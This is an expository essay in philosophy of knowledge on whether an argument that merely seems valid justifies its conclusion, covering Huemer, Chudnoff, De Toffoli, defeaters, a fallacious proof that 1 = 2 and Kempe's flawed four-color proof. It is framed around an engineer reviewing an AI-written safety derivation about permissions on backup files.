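# Accepting arguments that seem valid, and when to challenge derivations made by AI

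## What it means to accept an argument by default

People accept most arguments without proving that they are valid. They read the reasoning, each step seems to follow from the ones before it, nothing looks wrong, and they believe the conclusion. Philosophers who study knowledge disagree about whether that is good enough. Some hold that when an argument seems valid, people have a reason to believe its conclusion until they find grounds for doubt. Others hold that only an argument that is actually valid can justify believing its conclusion. Much of the dispute concerns mathematicians and their mistakes, but it now matters in practice because people have to judge long arguments written by AI systems, sometimes with safety at stake.

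A derivation is a chain of reasoning presented as establishing a conclusion from stated premises. Suppose an AI system has written a six-page derivation about a company's backup files. The premises describe the company's permission rules, and the conclusion is that no automated agent can delete a backup without a person's approval. An engineer reads all six pages and finds no error, and every step seems to her to follow. If she signs off on it, her colleagues will give the agents access to the backups that evening. Is finding no error enough reason for her to sign off?

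Accepting an argument by default means accepting it if it seems valid, unless there is a defeater, which is a reason that takes away the justification for accepting it. A reader who challenges a derivation instead names a premise or step and withholds acceptance until someone has supported it or independently checked it.

### Validity, and the impression of it

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The engineer therefore needs to know both whether the conclusion follows from the rules as stated in the derivation and whether the company's servers enforce those rules. Reading the six pages helps mostly with the first question. A derivation could be valid and still rest on a description of the permissions that went out of date last spring.

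Validity and soundness are properties of an argument, while justification is a property of a person's belief. A belief is inferentially justified when its justification comes from other beliefs. According to Malmgren's *Goodness, availability, and argument structure* (2020), most epistemologists assume that a person has inferential justification for a conclusion only if she already has justified beliefs in all the premises the argument needs, and only if the argument is good. A good argument need not be valid, since strong inductive arguments usually count too. These are minimum conditions, and Malmgren stresses that someone can have a good argument and still lack justification, for instance because she also has a defeater.

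After six pages, the engineer has an inferential seeming, the impression that a conclusion must be true, or probably is, given the premises. Chudnoff's *Inferential Seemings* describes it as the experience of seeing how a conclusion follows, and allows that the experience can be mistaken. Chudnoff also observes that the conclusion itself need not look true. The engineer may have no sense of whether the backups are safe, only that they must be if the rules are as stated. Nor does the impression force a judgment, so a reviewer can have it and still decline to accept the argument. Chudnoff imagines a reader who sees exactly how a conclusion follows but never comes to believe it, because someone calls her name or she starts to doubt herself.

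Prima facie justification is justification that stands unless something defeats it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of a bowl labeled "sugar". The label is reason enough to believe that the bowl contains sugar, but that justification is defeated if you put some in your coffee and it tastes of salt.

The salty coffee is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. An undermining defeater (many philosophers write "undercutting") shows that the support is defective and leaves the conclusion open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a visitor to a factory who sees red widgets on the assembly line, then learns from the superintendent that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor has lost his reason for thinking so. For the engineer,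 a log entry showing that an agent deleted a backup without approval would be a rebutting defeater. Discovering that a line on page four does not follow from page three, or that a premise is out of date, would be an undermining one.

### A "proof" that 1 = 2

A well-known piece of bad algebra illustrates both kinds of defeater. The version below comes from Spencer's *1=2*, a page of the University of Toronto Mathematics Network.

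| Step | Line | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = b | assumption |
| 2 | a² = ab | multiply both sides by a |
| 3 | a² + a² = a² + ab | add a² |
| 4 | 2a² = a² + ab | collect terms |
| 5 | 2a² − 2ab = a² + ab − 2ab | subtract 2ab |
| 6 | 2a² − 2ab = a² − ab | collect terms |
| 7 | 2(a² − ab) = 1(a² − ab) | take out the common factor |
| 8 | 2 = 1 | cancel the common factor |

Every line looks like school algebra. Someone who remembers that common factors cancel, but forgets that the factor must not be zero, will have an inferential seeming at every step. Step 1 made a equal to b, so a² − ab is zero, and cancelling it means dividing by zero. Step 7 amounts to 2 × 0 = 1 × 0, which is true. As Spencer explains, we can't infer from this whether 2 equals 1, because any number multiplied by zero is zero.

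Anyone who knows that 1 is not 2 has a rebutting defeater before finding the mistake. In *false proof 1 2*, Kun (2011) starts with this kind of objection to a shorter version of the puzzle: if the result held, all numbers would be equal, which is ridiculous, so something must have gone wrong. But this doesn't show where the mistake is. The undermining defeater is the division by zero in step 8. It invalidates only that last step, and steps 2 to 7 still follow from a = b. The faulty division also isn't a reason to think that 1 and 2 differ, which the reader already knew from elsewhere.

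Kun's version contains two divisions. One is invalid because it divides by a − b, which is zero. The other divides by b, which is valid because the opening line assumed that b is not zero. A reader who checks only whether each line seems to follow from the one above can miss this difference, because it depends on an assumption made several lines earlier.

There are also two ways to describe the error. As written, the argument is invalid, because a can equal b while 1 does not equal 2. If it included the premise that common factors always cancel, it would be valid but unsound, because that premise is false. Malmgren points out that philosophers have no settled rule for when to treat an incomplete-looking argument as having an unstated premise. Under either description, the reviewer's job is to identify what the step depends on and ask whether anyone has established it.

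The puzzle is easier than real derivations in one respect, because its conclusion is absurd. Spencer even tells visitors that there is a fallacy and invites them to click on the faulty step. Suppose that page four of the engineer's derivation contains this inference: every supervisor of an agent must approve any deletion the agent requests, so no deletion goes through without a person's approval. This sounds right, but it fails for an agent with no supervisor, which meets the requirement trivially because there is nobody whose approval is missing. (Similarly, in many programming languages, a test of whether every item on a list passes returns true when the list is empty.) Like the division by zero, the step holds except in one degenerate case, which the text never rules out. But here the conclusion is what everybody hoped for, so nothing absurd prompts the reader to recheck the steps. The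 conclusion may even be true, if every agent does have a supervisor.

### Inferring, following, and taking someone's word

"I went through the argument" can describe different states of mind. The engineer might start from the permission rules and work out for herself that the backups are safe. She might instead follow the AI's derivation and see how each line follows from the earlier ones. Her belief then still rests on the premises and on steps she understands, even though she didn't find them herself. Or she might read a summary that says a derivation exists, and believe it. She is then relying on testimony, which can be a perfectly good reason, but she depends on the reliability of whoever reported the steps to know whether they are sound.

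A reader can easily slide from following an argument into trusting its author. Chudnoff's example is a textbook argument about counting. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three numbers out of ten in order. Each group of three appears six times in that count, once for each ordering, so there are 720 / 6 = 120 groups. The textbook then jumps to a general formula in factorials and leaves out the algebra. One reader stops until the jump is clear to her. Another does not see how it works but agrees anyway. Both now believe the formula, and both would say that they had read the argument. But the second reader has taken out what Chudnoff calls "an additional epistemic loan", because his belief may now depend partly on trusting the author. If they later hear that the book is full of misprints, the first reader can go back to the algebra, but the second has little other reason to believe the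 formula.

The same shift can happen within one person. In *Mathematical Justification without Proof*, De Toffoli (2025) distinguishes believing a result on the basis of an argument from believing it because one takes oneself to have proved it, and reserves the term "mathematical justification" for the first. If the engineer reads the derivation on Monday and has forgotten the details when she signs on Friday, she is relying on having checked it and found that it seemed fine. This is also evidence, but of a different kind, and it is only as good as her checking.

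A reader of a long derivation will usually check some steps and accept others by default. She may follow the first five pages properly and go along with the sixth because the first five were so good. She can then truthfully say that she found nothing wrong in any of the six pages, but this is much weaker evidence that the sixth is correct.

### Having no doubts, and having looked for them

Someone can also find no error in an argument because he has not checked it. De Toffoli discusses Michael Huemer's case of the Irresponsible Mathematician, who has produced twenty pages of complex calculation. His premise is justified and his argument happens to be valid, but he has not checked it, and he knows he has often made mistakes in calculations. Huemer and De Toffoli disagree about a good deal, but both conclude that he is not justified in accepting the result. His track record and the lack of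 any check that might have made up for it defeat his justification.

Defeaters can also exist without anyone being aware of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes reasons for doubt that a person has from facts that would destroy her justification if she learned of them. On many accounts, such an unnoticed fact can prevent a true and justified belief from counting as knowledge, but it does not make the believer unreasonable. The hole on page four was such a fact as soon as the AI wrote that page.

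How easy to find must such a fact be before it counts? The philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined a woman whose friend Donald is in Italy for the summer. As a prank, Donald has arranged for her to receive letters from San Francisco saying that he is there, but she hasn't opened them. Some philosophers think the letters already stop her from knowing where Donald is, even though they are misleading and unread, because she could so easily read them. The engineer also has unread evidence within easy reach, in the file that lists which agents have supervisors, which she could check in a minute.

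Default acceptance, as defined above, requires that there be no defeater but doesn't specify how hard anyone must search for one. On a crude reading, a reviewer could keep her justification by reading fast and asking no questions. The Irresponsible Mathematician shows part of the solution, since known unreliability is itself a defeater. This helps less when a reviewer has no idea how often she misses errors.

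### Believing it and acting on it

The engineer has to decide what to believe and whether to sign the form, and the standards for the two can differ. Malmgren notes that epistemic justification applies primarily to beliefs, rather than to intentions or actions. Huemer relies on a similar distinction in *Phenomenal Conservatism*, his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his own theory that appearances justify beliefs. Critics had asked about a fanatic to whom it simply seems true that he should kill unbelievers. Huemer answers in part that an appearance provides some justification for believing, which may fall well short of what acting requires, and that a belief with very serious consequences may need more justification and more investigation first.

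A defender of default acceptance can therefore say, without contradiction, that the engineer may believe the backups are safe but should not yet sign. Suppose she is 98% confident, which is enough for most purposes. If losing the backups would set the company back a thousand working days, the remaining 2% is an expected loss of twenty days, while asking whether every agent has a supervisor takes a few minutes. If little were at stake and the decision were easy to reverse, she might reasonably act on an argument she only half believes. A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to support a decision as well as a belief.

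Three views differ on whether the engineer is justified in believing the conclusion. Under default acceptance, in the form of Huemer's inferential conservatism, she has prima facie justification because the derivation seems valid to her, whether or not it has a hole. Under the proof requirement, she has none, because only a genuine proof justifies belief in a conclusion reached by deduction. *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli, 2020) calls this requirement the received view about mathematics. Under De Toffoli's own community-standards view, the engineer's justification depends on whether the derivation is a "simil-proof", an argument that meets a competent community's standards for proofs whether or not it contains an error.

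## The case for accepting an argument that seems valid

Michael Huemer's case for accepting arguments by default starts with ordinary appearances. If you glance out of the window and there seems to be a squirrel outside, it makes sense to believe there is one unless you have some reason for doubt. You don't first need evidence that your eyes are working. In 2001 Huemer generalized this into a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism: if something seems true to someone, then, in the absence of defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it.

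As Huemer explains in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the principle also covers memories, awareness of one's own mental states, and intellectual appearances, such as the impression that nothing completely blue can also be red. He takes an appearance to be a kind of experience, distinct from a belief, since a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. An appearance also differs from an inclination to believe. A man who is inclined to believe in an afterlife only because he wants there to be one doesn't have an appearance that there is one, so he gets no justification from the principle.

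Believing something is also not evidence for it. The philosopher Richard Foley imagined someone who forms a belief even though her evidence falls just short of justifying it. If believing something counted in its favor, as a rival view called doxastic conservatism holds, her belief would become justified simply because she had formed it. Likewise, a reviewer who accepted a derivation last week has no extra evidence for it today just because she already believes it. Huemer does think she may go on believing it. *Evidence Is Seemings* argues that people need evidence to acquire a belief but not to keep one, provided that their memory is working normally and no defeater turns up.

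### From appearances to arguments

The principle needs adjusting before it applies to arguments. It covers what seems true, but the conclusion of an argument may seem to follow from the premises without seeming true itself. And if the engineer had merely guessed at the permission rules, deriving a conclusion from them shouldn't give her a justified belief, even if every step seemed valid.

Huemer dealt with both difficulties in a 2016 essay called "Inferential Appearances", whose conditions Moretti, in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, sets out one by one. Write E for the premises and P for the conclusion. A person's belief in P is justified by inference from E when:

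1. her belief in E is itself justified to some degree;
2. she has an inferential seeming that P is true, or probably true, in light of E;
3. her justification for E does not depend on her already having justification for P;
4. she has no defeater strong enough to leave P completely unjustified;
5. her belief in E causes her belief in P by way of the inferential seeming.

The last condition excludes beliefs with freak causes. Huemer imagines someone who sees that E supports P but refuses to believe P because it would make her unhappy. A well-meaning brain scientist notices this and induces the belief in her. She now believes P and has good evidence for it, but she didn't infer it from E.

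This is inferential conservatism. Under condition 1, the derivation gives the engineer no reason to believe its conclusion if she has no reason to think that the servers enforce the rules it starts from. But E only has to seem to her to support P, whether or not it actually does.

Many inferences also rely on unstated beliefs. Suppose you come home to a shredded couch, remember that the cat has been in all day, and conclude that the cat did it. You are relying on your beliefs that cats have sharp claws and that fabric doesn't shred itself, though neither crosses your mind. Huemer allows for this by letting the conclusion seem true relative to a person's background information. The engineer could miss the gap on page four of her derivation in the same way. If she assumes that every agent has a supervisor, the step will seem right to her, and she may never notice the assumption.

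### The Unfortunate Mathematician

Huemer's main example is a skilled mathematician who has just finished an apparent proof of P from a single premise E. The reasoning was not especially difficult and the result is not especially surprising. He has checked every step very carefully and has no reason to suspect an error. But the proof contains a subtle one, and E does not support P at all. Is he justified in believing P?

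Huemer has consistently answered yes, but his explanation has changed. In *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification* (2002), he held that premises justify a conclusion only if they actually make it probable. The mathematician's premise doesn't make P probable, so Huemer appealed to another proposition, that the mathematician has just proved P. This proposition is false, but the mathematician is justified in believing it, and it is a good reason to believe P. By 2016 Huemer had dropped the requirement that premises actually support the conclusion. He now says that the apparent proof itself justifies the mathematician in believing P, because it makes it seem that P must be correct given the premises.

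De Toffoli thinks the later explanation describes the case better. The mathematician believes P because of the steps he went through, and "I have just proved this" isn't one of them. The choice also affects what a challenger has to question. On the 2002 reading, the mathematician's evidence is a claim about himself, so his skill as a checker is part of the case for P from the start, whereas on the 2016 reading it becomes relevant only if somebody gives him a reason to doubt it.

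Many philosophers reject both explanations because they think a fallacious inference cannot justify anything. Huemer notes that a phenomenal conservative could accept this objection by restricting the principle to beliefs that don't come from inference and adopting another rule for the rest, but he prefers to apply the principle to inferences too. If the mathematician looked over his careful proof and refused to believe the result, it is hard to see what reason he could give. He can't point to the error, since he doesn't know about it, and as far as he can tell nothing else is wrong.

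### The regress

A stricter rule, such as Richard Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification, would let you accept a conclusion only if you are also justified in believing that the premises support it. This can lead to an infinite regress, even though it sounds like ordinary caution.

Lewis Carroll published the best-known version of the problem in 1895, as a dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He says he must accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, only if he also accepts (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. Achilles gets him to accept C, but the Tortoise can then ask for a fourth premise, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. Every statement that the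 argument is valid becomes another premise, which leaves open whether the longer argument is valid.

Fumerton's requirement concerns justification, but it leads to a similar problem. Under it, the engineer is justified in believing P on the basis of E only if she has a justified belief that E supports P. If she infers that belief from something else, E1 (a logic textbook, say), she needs a justified belief that E1 supports the claim that E supports P. If she infers that from E2, she needs another one about E2. Nobody has infinitely many beliefs of this kind, so if each has to come from a further inference, nobody has ever been justified in inferring anything.

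To stop the regress, something other than another inferred belief has to connect the premises to the conclusion. Huemer's answer is an inferential seeming. Valaris (2020), in *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition*, attributes a similar reply to Chris Tucker. According to Tucker, reasoning requires that the premises seem to the thinker to support the conclusion, but a seeming, unlike a belief, can't be justified or unjustified, so it needs no justification of its own. Tucker's reply is also compatible with what Paul Boghossian calls the Taking Condition, that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. If she can take them to support it by having a seeming, she doesn't need an extra premise.

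There are other ways to stop the regress. Fumerton's own solution is that a person can be directly acquainted with the relation between premises and conclusion, as she might be with her own pain. Nobody can be acquainted with a relation that isn't there, so on this view the Unfortunate Mathematician is not justified. Valaris keeps the belief-like "takings" that Tucker gives up and thinks the regress objection to them has an answer. In *Memory and Justification*, Moya and Grimaltos (2000) agree with Christopher Hookway that Fumerton's principle doesn't have the skeptical consequences Fumerton sees in it.

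So the regress is a good reason to think that people can accept arguments without first proving them valid. It gives much less support to the claim that a mistaken impression of validity is enough. Someone could argue that the regress stops when a person correctly sees that the conclusion follows, and that the mathematician never saw this.

### The charge of self-defeat

In Huemer (2007), in *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism*, the charge is that anyone who denies the principle holds a view that cannot be both true and justified. The argument goes roughly like this:

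1. Apart from obviously irrational cases such as wishful thinking, all our beliefs rest directly or indirectly on appearances.
2. A belief is unjustified if what it rests on is not a source of justification.
3. So if appearances are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that appearances are not a source of justification.

Laurence BonJour objects that a critic can make a narrower claim, that some appearances justify beliefs and others don't, even when there are no defeaters. Peter Markie adds that appearances might justify beliefs only under certain background conditions, which Huemer's principle leaves out. McCain and Moretti develop a theory of this kind in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*. They hold that an appearance justifies a belief when the truth of the belief is part of the best explanation of why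 the person has the appearance. On this theory, appearances can justify many beliefs even though phenomenal conservatism is false.

The self-defeat charge is even weaker when the subject is inference. Suppose a philosopher argues against inferential conservatism, and Huemer asks why she believes her conclusion. She will have to admit that the argument seems valid to her, but she can add that it is valid. Her view is that seeming valid is not enough, so she can rely on an argument that meets her own standard without defeating her view. She may be wrong about whether it does, and she can't check without relying on how things seem to her, which is awkward but not contradictory.

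### Two derivations that look the same

Huemer's other argument is for internalism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on the believer's own mental states. Suppose the engineer reads a second derivation, which concludes that the payroll database is safe. She checks both equally carefully, they seem equally good to her, and she has no doubts about either, but only the payroll derivation is valid. If justification required validity, she ought to believe that the payroll database is safe but not that the backups are. Huemer argues that, to explain herself, she would have to say that both conclusions seem equally well supported to her in every way, but that she believes only one of them, for no reason she can give. This would be a very odd thing for a rational person to say. Huemer concludes that how things seem to her determines what she is justified in believing.

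Someone who thinks that justification requires validity can reply that she was saying which of the two beliefs is justified, not telling the engineer what to do. People often can't tell from the inside which of their beliefs are justified. Huemer finds this hard to accept in extreme cases, since it implies that a brain in a vat, with experiences just like yours and no way of discovering its situation, would be constantly irrational through no fault in its thinking.

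Even if Huemer is right, his argument only shows that the engineer should treat the two derivations alike, which she could also do by withholding judgment on both. McCain and Moretti quote a passage in which Matthew McGrath tries to fill this gap. Suppose something seems true to you, and you have no evidence that it's false or that the seeming is unreliable. You could disbelieve it, withhold judgment, or believe it. McGrath thinks belief is the only reasonable choice.

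This is very plausible for a squirrel on the lawn. With a six-page derivation, withholding judgment looks like a serious option, and its merit depends on how much worse it is to believe something false than to miss something true. McCain and Moretti suggest that most people would give priority to avoiding false beliefs, since few would believe a claim when the evidence only slightly favors it. A defender of the default can accept this and say that we should withhold judgment when an impression is weak and believe it when it is clear and firm. Then a lot depends on how firm the engineer's impression is after six pages.

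### A valid proof that its author never checked

The Irresponsible Mathematician seems to be a counterexample to this view. His argument seems valid to him, and it is valid, but he isn't justified in believing the result, because he hasn't checked his twenty pages of calculation and knows that he often makes mistakes. Huemer replies that the mathematician has prima facie justification at first, but that what he knows about his record defeats it. If Huemer is right, a valid argument isn't sufficient for justified belief. It isn't necessary either, since the Unfortunate Mathematician is justified without one.

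The reply depends on the mathematician knowing his record. If he were just as careless but didn't know it, and had no other grounds for doubt, he would be justified on Huemer's view. This is one reason De Toffoli finds the view too generous. But general knowledge can also give grounds for doubt. Most people who have done long calculations know that small chances of error add up over many steps, so an author who remembers no bad record may still have a reason to check.

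Some critics, including BonJour, think that an appearance justifies a belief only if the person has a positive reason to think her appearances are reliable. The engineer would then need evidence that she is good at spotting errors in derivations before she could trust her impression of this one. Huemer answers that if appearances need this kind of backing, it is unclear why every other source of justification wouldn't need it too, including her evidence about her own reliability, which would start another regress. On his view, she can begin without evidence that she is a good checker, as long as she doesn't ignore any evidence that she is a bad one.

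### What happens when she notices the impression

Moretti's objection is about people who reflect on their own impressions. While the engineer is reading, she is thinking about agents and permissions. Then she notices that the derivation seems valid to her, and she can ask why. She may have understood it, but she may also be tired, be getting an illness that affects her reasoning, or be deceived by a demon of the kind Descartes imagined. Any of these would explain the same impression. Moretti argues that if she has no independent reason to rule out the others, it would be arbitrary to pick the explanation on which she is right, and her belief is no longer justified. If she does have such a reason, her belief is still justified, but it now depends partly on that reason.

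She can't solve this by reasoning that the derivation is valid because it seems valid, and that nothing has therefore misled her. She also can't list a hundred arguments that have seemed valid to her, count each as valid because it seemed so, and conclude that her impressions have always been correct. Moretti rejects both moves because they use an impression as evidence of its own accuracy.

Moretti's own response on Huemer's behalf treats everyday errors and radical deception differently. The engineer can usually find evidence about everyday errors. She knows whether she slept, and what she knows about drugs makes it unlikely that she has swallowed one that interferes with logic. Evidence doesn't help against the demon, because the demon could have faked it. For that case, Moretti suggests borrowing Crispin Wright's theory of entitlement, which says that rational thinkers may accept by default,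 without evidence, that no such deception is going on. Critics have objected that such an entitlement isn't epistemic justification. Moretti's *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness* (2018) had already concluded that the original principle could provide a rationale for everyday practice but not an effective answer to the skeptic.

Merely thinking of an error may not be enough to cause the trouble. In one of Moretti's examples, a person finds that she is as likely as not to be the victim of a deception. She should certainly stop trusting the appearance, but she has learned something alarming, whereas the engineer has only thought of a possibility. McCain and Moretti have since given a different argument. They say that phenomenal conservatives think an appearance can justify a belief because of its "feel of truth", but that this feeling goes away once you notice that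 you are having a mental representation, which might be inaccurate. That is partly a claim about psychology, and it is doubtful for simple arguments, since a two-line syllogism can seem just as valid after you notice that it seems valid to you.

Still, the objection matters more for reviewers than for most people. Moretti grants that people rarely reflect on their inferential seemings in everyday life, so their justification is usually safe. But a reviewer's job is to ask whether a derivation seems valid because it is valid or for some other reason. If Moretti is right, a conscientious reviewer can't rely on that impression alone and needs some independent evidence that she wasn't tired, hurried or lacking the expertise to judge it.

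### Whether a bad argument supports its conclusion

Chudnoff believes in inferential seemings but thinks they justify less than Huemer claims. He holds that if you see how a conclusion follows from some premises, you have prima facie justification for believing that it follows. But your justification for believing the conclusion itself depends on the support the premises really provide, and in a bad argument they provide none. So the Unfortunate Mathematician's proof does not justify him in believing P.

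Chudnoff also argues that Huemer hasn't explained how inferential seemings work. If such a seeming represents only the conclusion, and thinking about the premises causes it, it is unclear why it should justify any belief about the connection between the premises and the conclusion. If it instead represents that connection, the natural response is to believe that the conclusion follows. But to get from that belief to the conclusion itself, you would have to add "the conclusion follows" as a premise, as the Tortoise wanted.

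Chudnoff bases his own solution on an analogy with indirect requests. A visitor who says "I am freezing" states a fact and, in the right setting, also asks the host to turn down the air conditioning. He suggests that when a person has an intuition that a conclusion follows, the intuition can also direct her to draw it, if she accepts the premises and is interested in the conclusion. He admits that this idea needs a lot more work.

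In practice, Chudnoff's view may differ little from Huemer's. The Unfortunate Mathematician is justified in believing E. If an intuition can justify even when it is mistaken, he also has prima facie justification for believing that if E is true, P is true. From these two beliefs he can validly infer P in one line. De Toffoli describes a similar inference and says the justification it gives is real but indirect, since the belief isn't based on the mathematics. So Chudnoff could deny that the flawed proof supports P and still allow the mathematician some justification for believing P. This would be close to what Huemer said in 2002.

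### Impressions that come from bias or hope

Markie gives an example of an appearance with a terrible origin. You look at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, it suddenly seems to you that someone planted it on April 24, 1914. Huemer might seem committed to saying that you have some justification for believing this. He answers that any normal adult would have a defeater, because she knows that people can't tell when a tree was planted by looking at it. If we imagine someone who doesn't know even this, Huemer thinks the case becomes so strange that we shouldn't put much trust in our intuitions about it.

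Susanna Siegel gives a more ordinary example. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. Because she believes it, his face looks angry to her, although nobody else would see it that way. She doesn't realize that her belief is affecting what she sees. On Huemer's view, the way his face looks to her now gives her some justification for believing that he is angry, so her baseless belief has produced evidence for itself.

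Huemer accepts this result and defends it with an example. Suppose you write a false diary entry saying that you petted a black cat today. Ten years later, having forgotten the event, you find the entry and believe it. Your belief is clearly justified, even if you wrote the entry because of an irrational belief, such as taking a dog for a cat. You gave your later self misleading evidence, and your later self is reasonable to follow it. Other defenders of the view separate the person from the belief. Matthew Skene suggests that we judge Jill irrational and mistakenly extend this judgment to her belief.

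The diary story works well because the reader has forgotten how the entry came about and because diaries are usually honest. But the engineer knows that her colleagues are waiting for her signature and that people tend to check arguments less carefully when they like the conclusion. If this makes the steps look better to her than they should, she has at least a partial undermining defeater, and Huemer can accept this. However, a reviewer who had never noticed this tendency in herself or anyone else would keep her justification in full, so the principle has the uncomfortable result that people who know least about their own biases keep the most justification.

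### How much justification it gives

On Huemer's principle, a seeming provides "at least some" justification, which can be slight. Moretti reads the 2001 version as saying that a seeming provides enough justification for belief. Huemer claimed less in the 2007 version because he worried that a weak and wavering appearance couldn't provide that much. Smithies writes in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* that, on Huemer's view, the degree of justification is proportional to the strength of the seeming. So the engineer's justification depends on how clearly she sees each step. She has much less justification for accepting a step if her reaction is "I suppose that's right" than if it is "of course".

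Smithies accepts that a seeming gives a person some justification but denies that all justification comes from seemings. He also thinks that only perceptual experiences and perceptual memories have the special force that lets a seeming justify a belief. If he is right, the principle applies to seeing a squirrel but not to following a derivation, so inferential justification needs a different explanation.

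The principle is also not a claim that appearances are generally reliable, and it doesn't set how much justification anyone needs before acting. If page four barely seems right to the engineer, she has only a weak reason to believe that the backups are safe, and spending a minute checking the list of supervisors would give her a better one.

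## The case for requiring a proof

The permission rules in the engineer's derivation could all be true while an agent with no supervisor deletes a backup that nobody approved. So the rules don't support the conclusion, and they didn't support it before anyone noticed the gap. The proof requirement extends this point to the engineer's justification for accepting the conclusion. Because only a genuine proof counts, a fallacious argument gives her no justification, however good it looks and however carefully she has read it.

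The main argument for requiring a proof is that justification should lead people toward the truth. De Toffoli quotes Chris Tucker, who explains that philosophers usually require good support as well as justified premises because, without both, a justified conclusion needn't be likely to be true. In a deduction, the premises support the conclusion by entailing it. If they only had to seem to entail it, true premises could justify belief in anything, as long as the error was well hidden. For example, a student who has forgotten that you can't divide by zero might find every line of a derivation from a = b to 2 = 1 convincing, but the assumption that a = b still gives the student no reason to think that 2 = 1.

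People also talk differently about bad proofs and bad evidence. If the bowl labeled "sugar" turns out to contain salt, you would still say that the label was a reason to expect sugar. But nobody who spots the division by zero says that a = b used to be a reason to believe that 2 = 1. This difference isn't decisive, because the student might be more like the factory visitor, who had a reason to think the widgets were red until he heard about the lamps. The visitor, though, could rely on the fact that things that look red usually are red, while there is no usual case in which a = b supports 2 = 1.

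The requirement applies only to the reasons for belief that a person can get from a deduction. She might have other reasons to believe the conclusion, such as an expert's word. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has no known proof, but computers have checked an enormous number of cases without finding an exception. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, says that mathematicians treat a claim without a proof as a mere conjecture, but he also makes a case for non-deductive evidence. A defender of the proof requirement can agree that the computer checks are a good reason to believe Goldbach's conjecture, and need only deny that a fallacious proof would add anything to them.

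### From Frege to ideal rationality

De Toffoli calls the general outlook the "logical conception" and traces it to Gottlob Frege, the German logician who tried to derive arithmetic from logic, and then to the logical empiricists of the twentieth century. She quotes Philip Kitcher, who describes these philosophers as wanting to explain justification through the logical properties of propositions and the logical relations between them, leaving psychology out. On this view, whether a belief is justified depends on what follows from what, not on how clear the steps seemed or how long anyone spent on them.

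Declan Smithies defends a modern version of this view for beliefs that don't depend on evidence from the senses. He argues that an ideally rational person would be certain of every logical truth, and that the logical facts themselves justify these beliefs. Following a proof can put a person in a position to use this justification, but the experience of following it doesn't provide the justification. Nobody is certain of every logical truth, but people can fall short of Smithies's ideal without deserving blame.

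The philosopher YuTang Wu defends infallibilism about mathematical justification, the view that a justified mathematical belief can't be false. Wu's defense distinguishes justification for a mathematical belief, which is infallible, from justification for the judgment that the belief is justified, which is fallible. So a mathematician could have good reason to judge that her belief is justified when it isn't.

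According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all contemporary epistemologists would call themselves fallibilists rather than infallibilists, but someone could be a fallibilist about empirical science and make an exception for mathematical reasoning. The exception has some appeal because a scientist's evidence usually leaves some chance that her theory is false, whereas a correct proof from true premises leaves none. But careful people sometimes think they have a correct proof when they don't.

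### Kempe's proof

In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published an argument for the four-color conjecture, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions have the same color. Kempe and his reviewers checked the argument, and according to De Toffoli nobody dissented for eleven years. In 1890 Percy Heawood found a counterexample to one of its cases.

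Kempe's method was to leave one region out, color the rest of the map with four colors, and then put the region back. He could always choose a region with at most five neighbors, because every map has one. If the neighbors use at most three colors, there is a color left for the missing region. If they use all four, some of the other regions have to change color first.

Suppose the missing region has four neighbors, which are red, green, blue and yellow in clockwise order. The red neighbor belongs to a chain of all the regions you can reach from it by passing only through red and blue regions. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbor, you can swap red and blue throughout the chain. Neighboring regions still have different colors, and the red neighbor is now blue, so you can color the missing region red. If the chain does include the blue neighbor, the chain and the missing region form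 a ring that separates the green neighbor from the yellow one. No chain of green and yellow regions can cross the ring, so you can swap green and yellow on the green neighbor's side and color the missing region green. This part of the argument is correct, and mathematicians still use these "Kempe chains".

The mistake is in the case of five neighbors. Suppose that, in clockwise order, they are red, blue, red, green and yellow. Kempe's argument then goes roughly like this:

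1. Try to free blue by swapping blue and green, or blue and yellow, in a chain that starts from the blue neighbor.
2. If neither swap frees it, one chain must connect the blue neighbor to the green one, and another must connect it to the yellow one. Each chain forms a ring with the missing region.
3. The blue-green ring separates the second red neighbor from the yellow neighbor. So swap red and yellow in the chain from that red neighbor, which turns it yellow.
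4. The blue-yellow ring separates the first red neighbor from the green neighbor. So swap red and green in the chain from that red neighbor, which turns it green.
5. No neighbor is red any more, so color the missing region red.

Either swap is safe by itself, but the two rings can cross at a blue region. The swap in step 3 can then turn a yellow part of the blue-yellow ring red, which breaks the ring that step 4 relies on. A chain of red and green regions may now run through the gap to the green neighbor, and if it does, the second swap turns that neighbor red. Kempe had shown that each swap was safe on the original map, but he needed the second to be safe after the first, and Heawood found a map on which it isn't.

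Heawood also showed that Kempe's method proves a weaker result, that five colors are always enough. No one proved that four are enough until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did so using a large computer calculation and ideas drawn from Kempe.

So Kempe's conclusion was true, which creates a small difficulty for the proof requirement. An argument is usually defined as valid if it can't have true premises and a false conclusion. The four-color theorem can't be false, so every argument for it, however bad, is valid by this definition, and so Kempe's was too. The requirement therefore has to be that each step follows from what comes before it, and Kempe's fourth step didn't.

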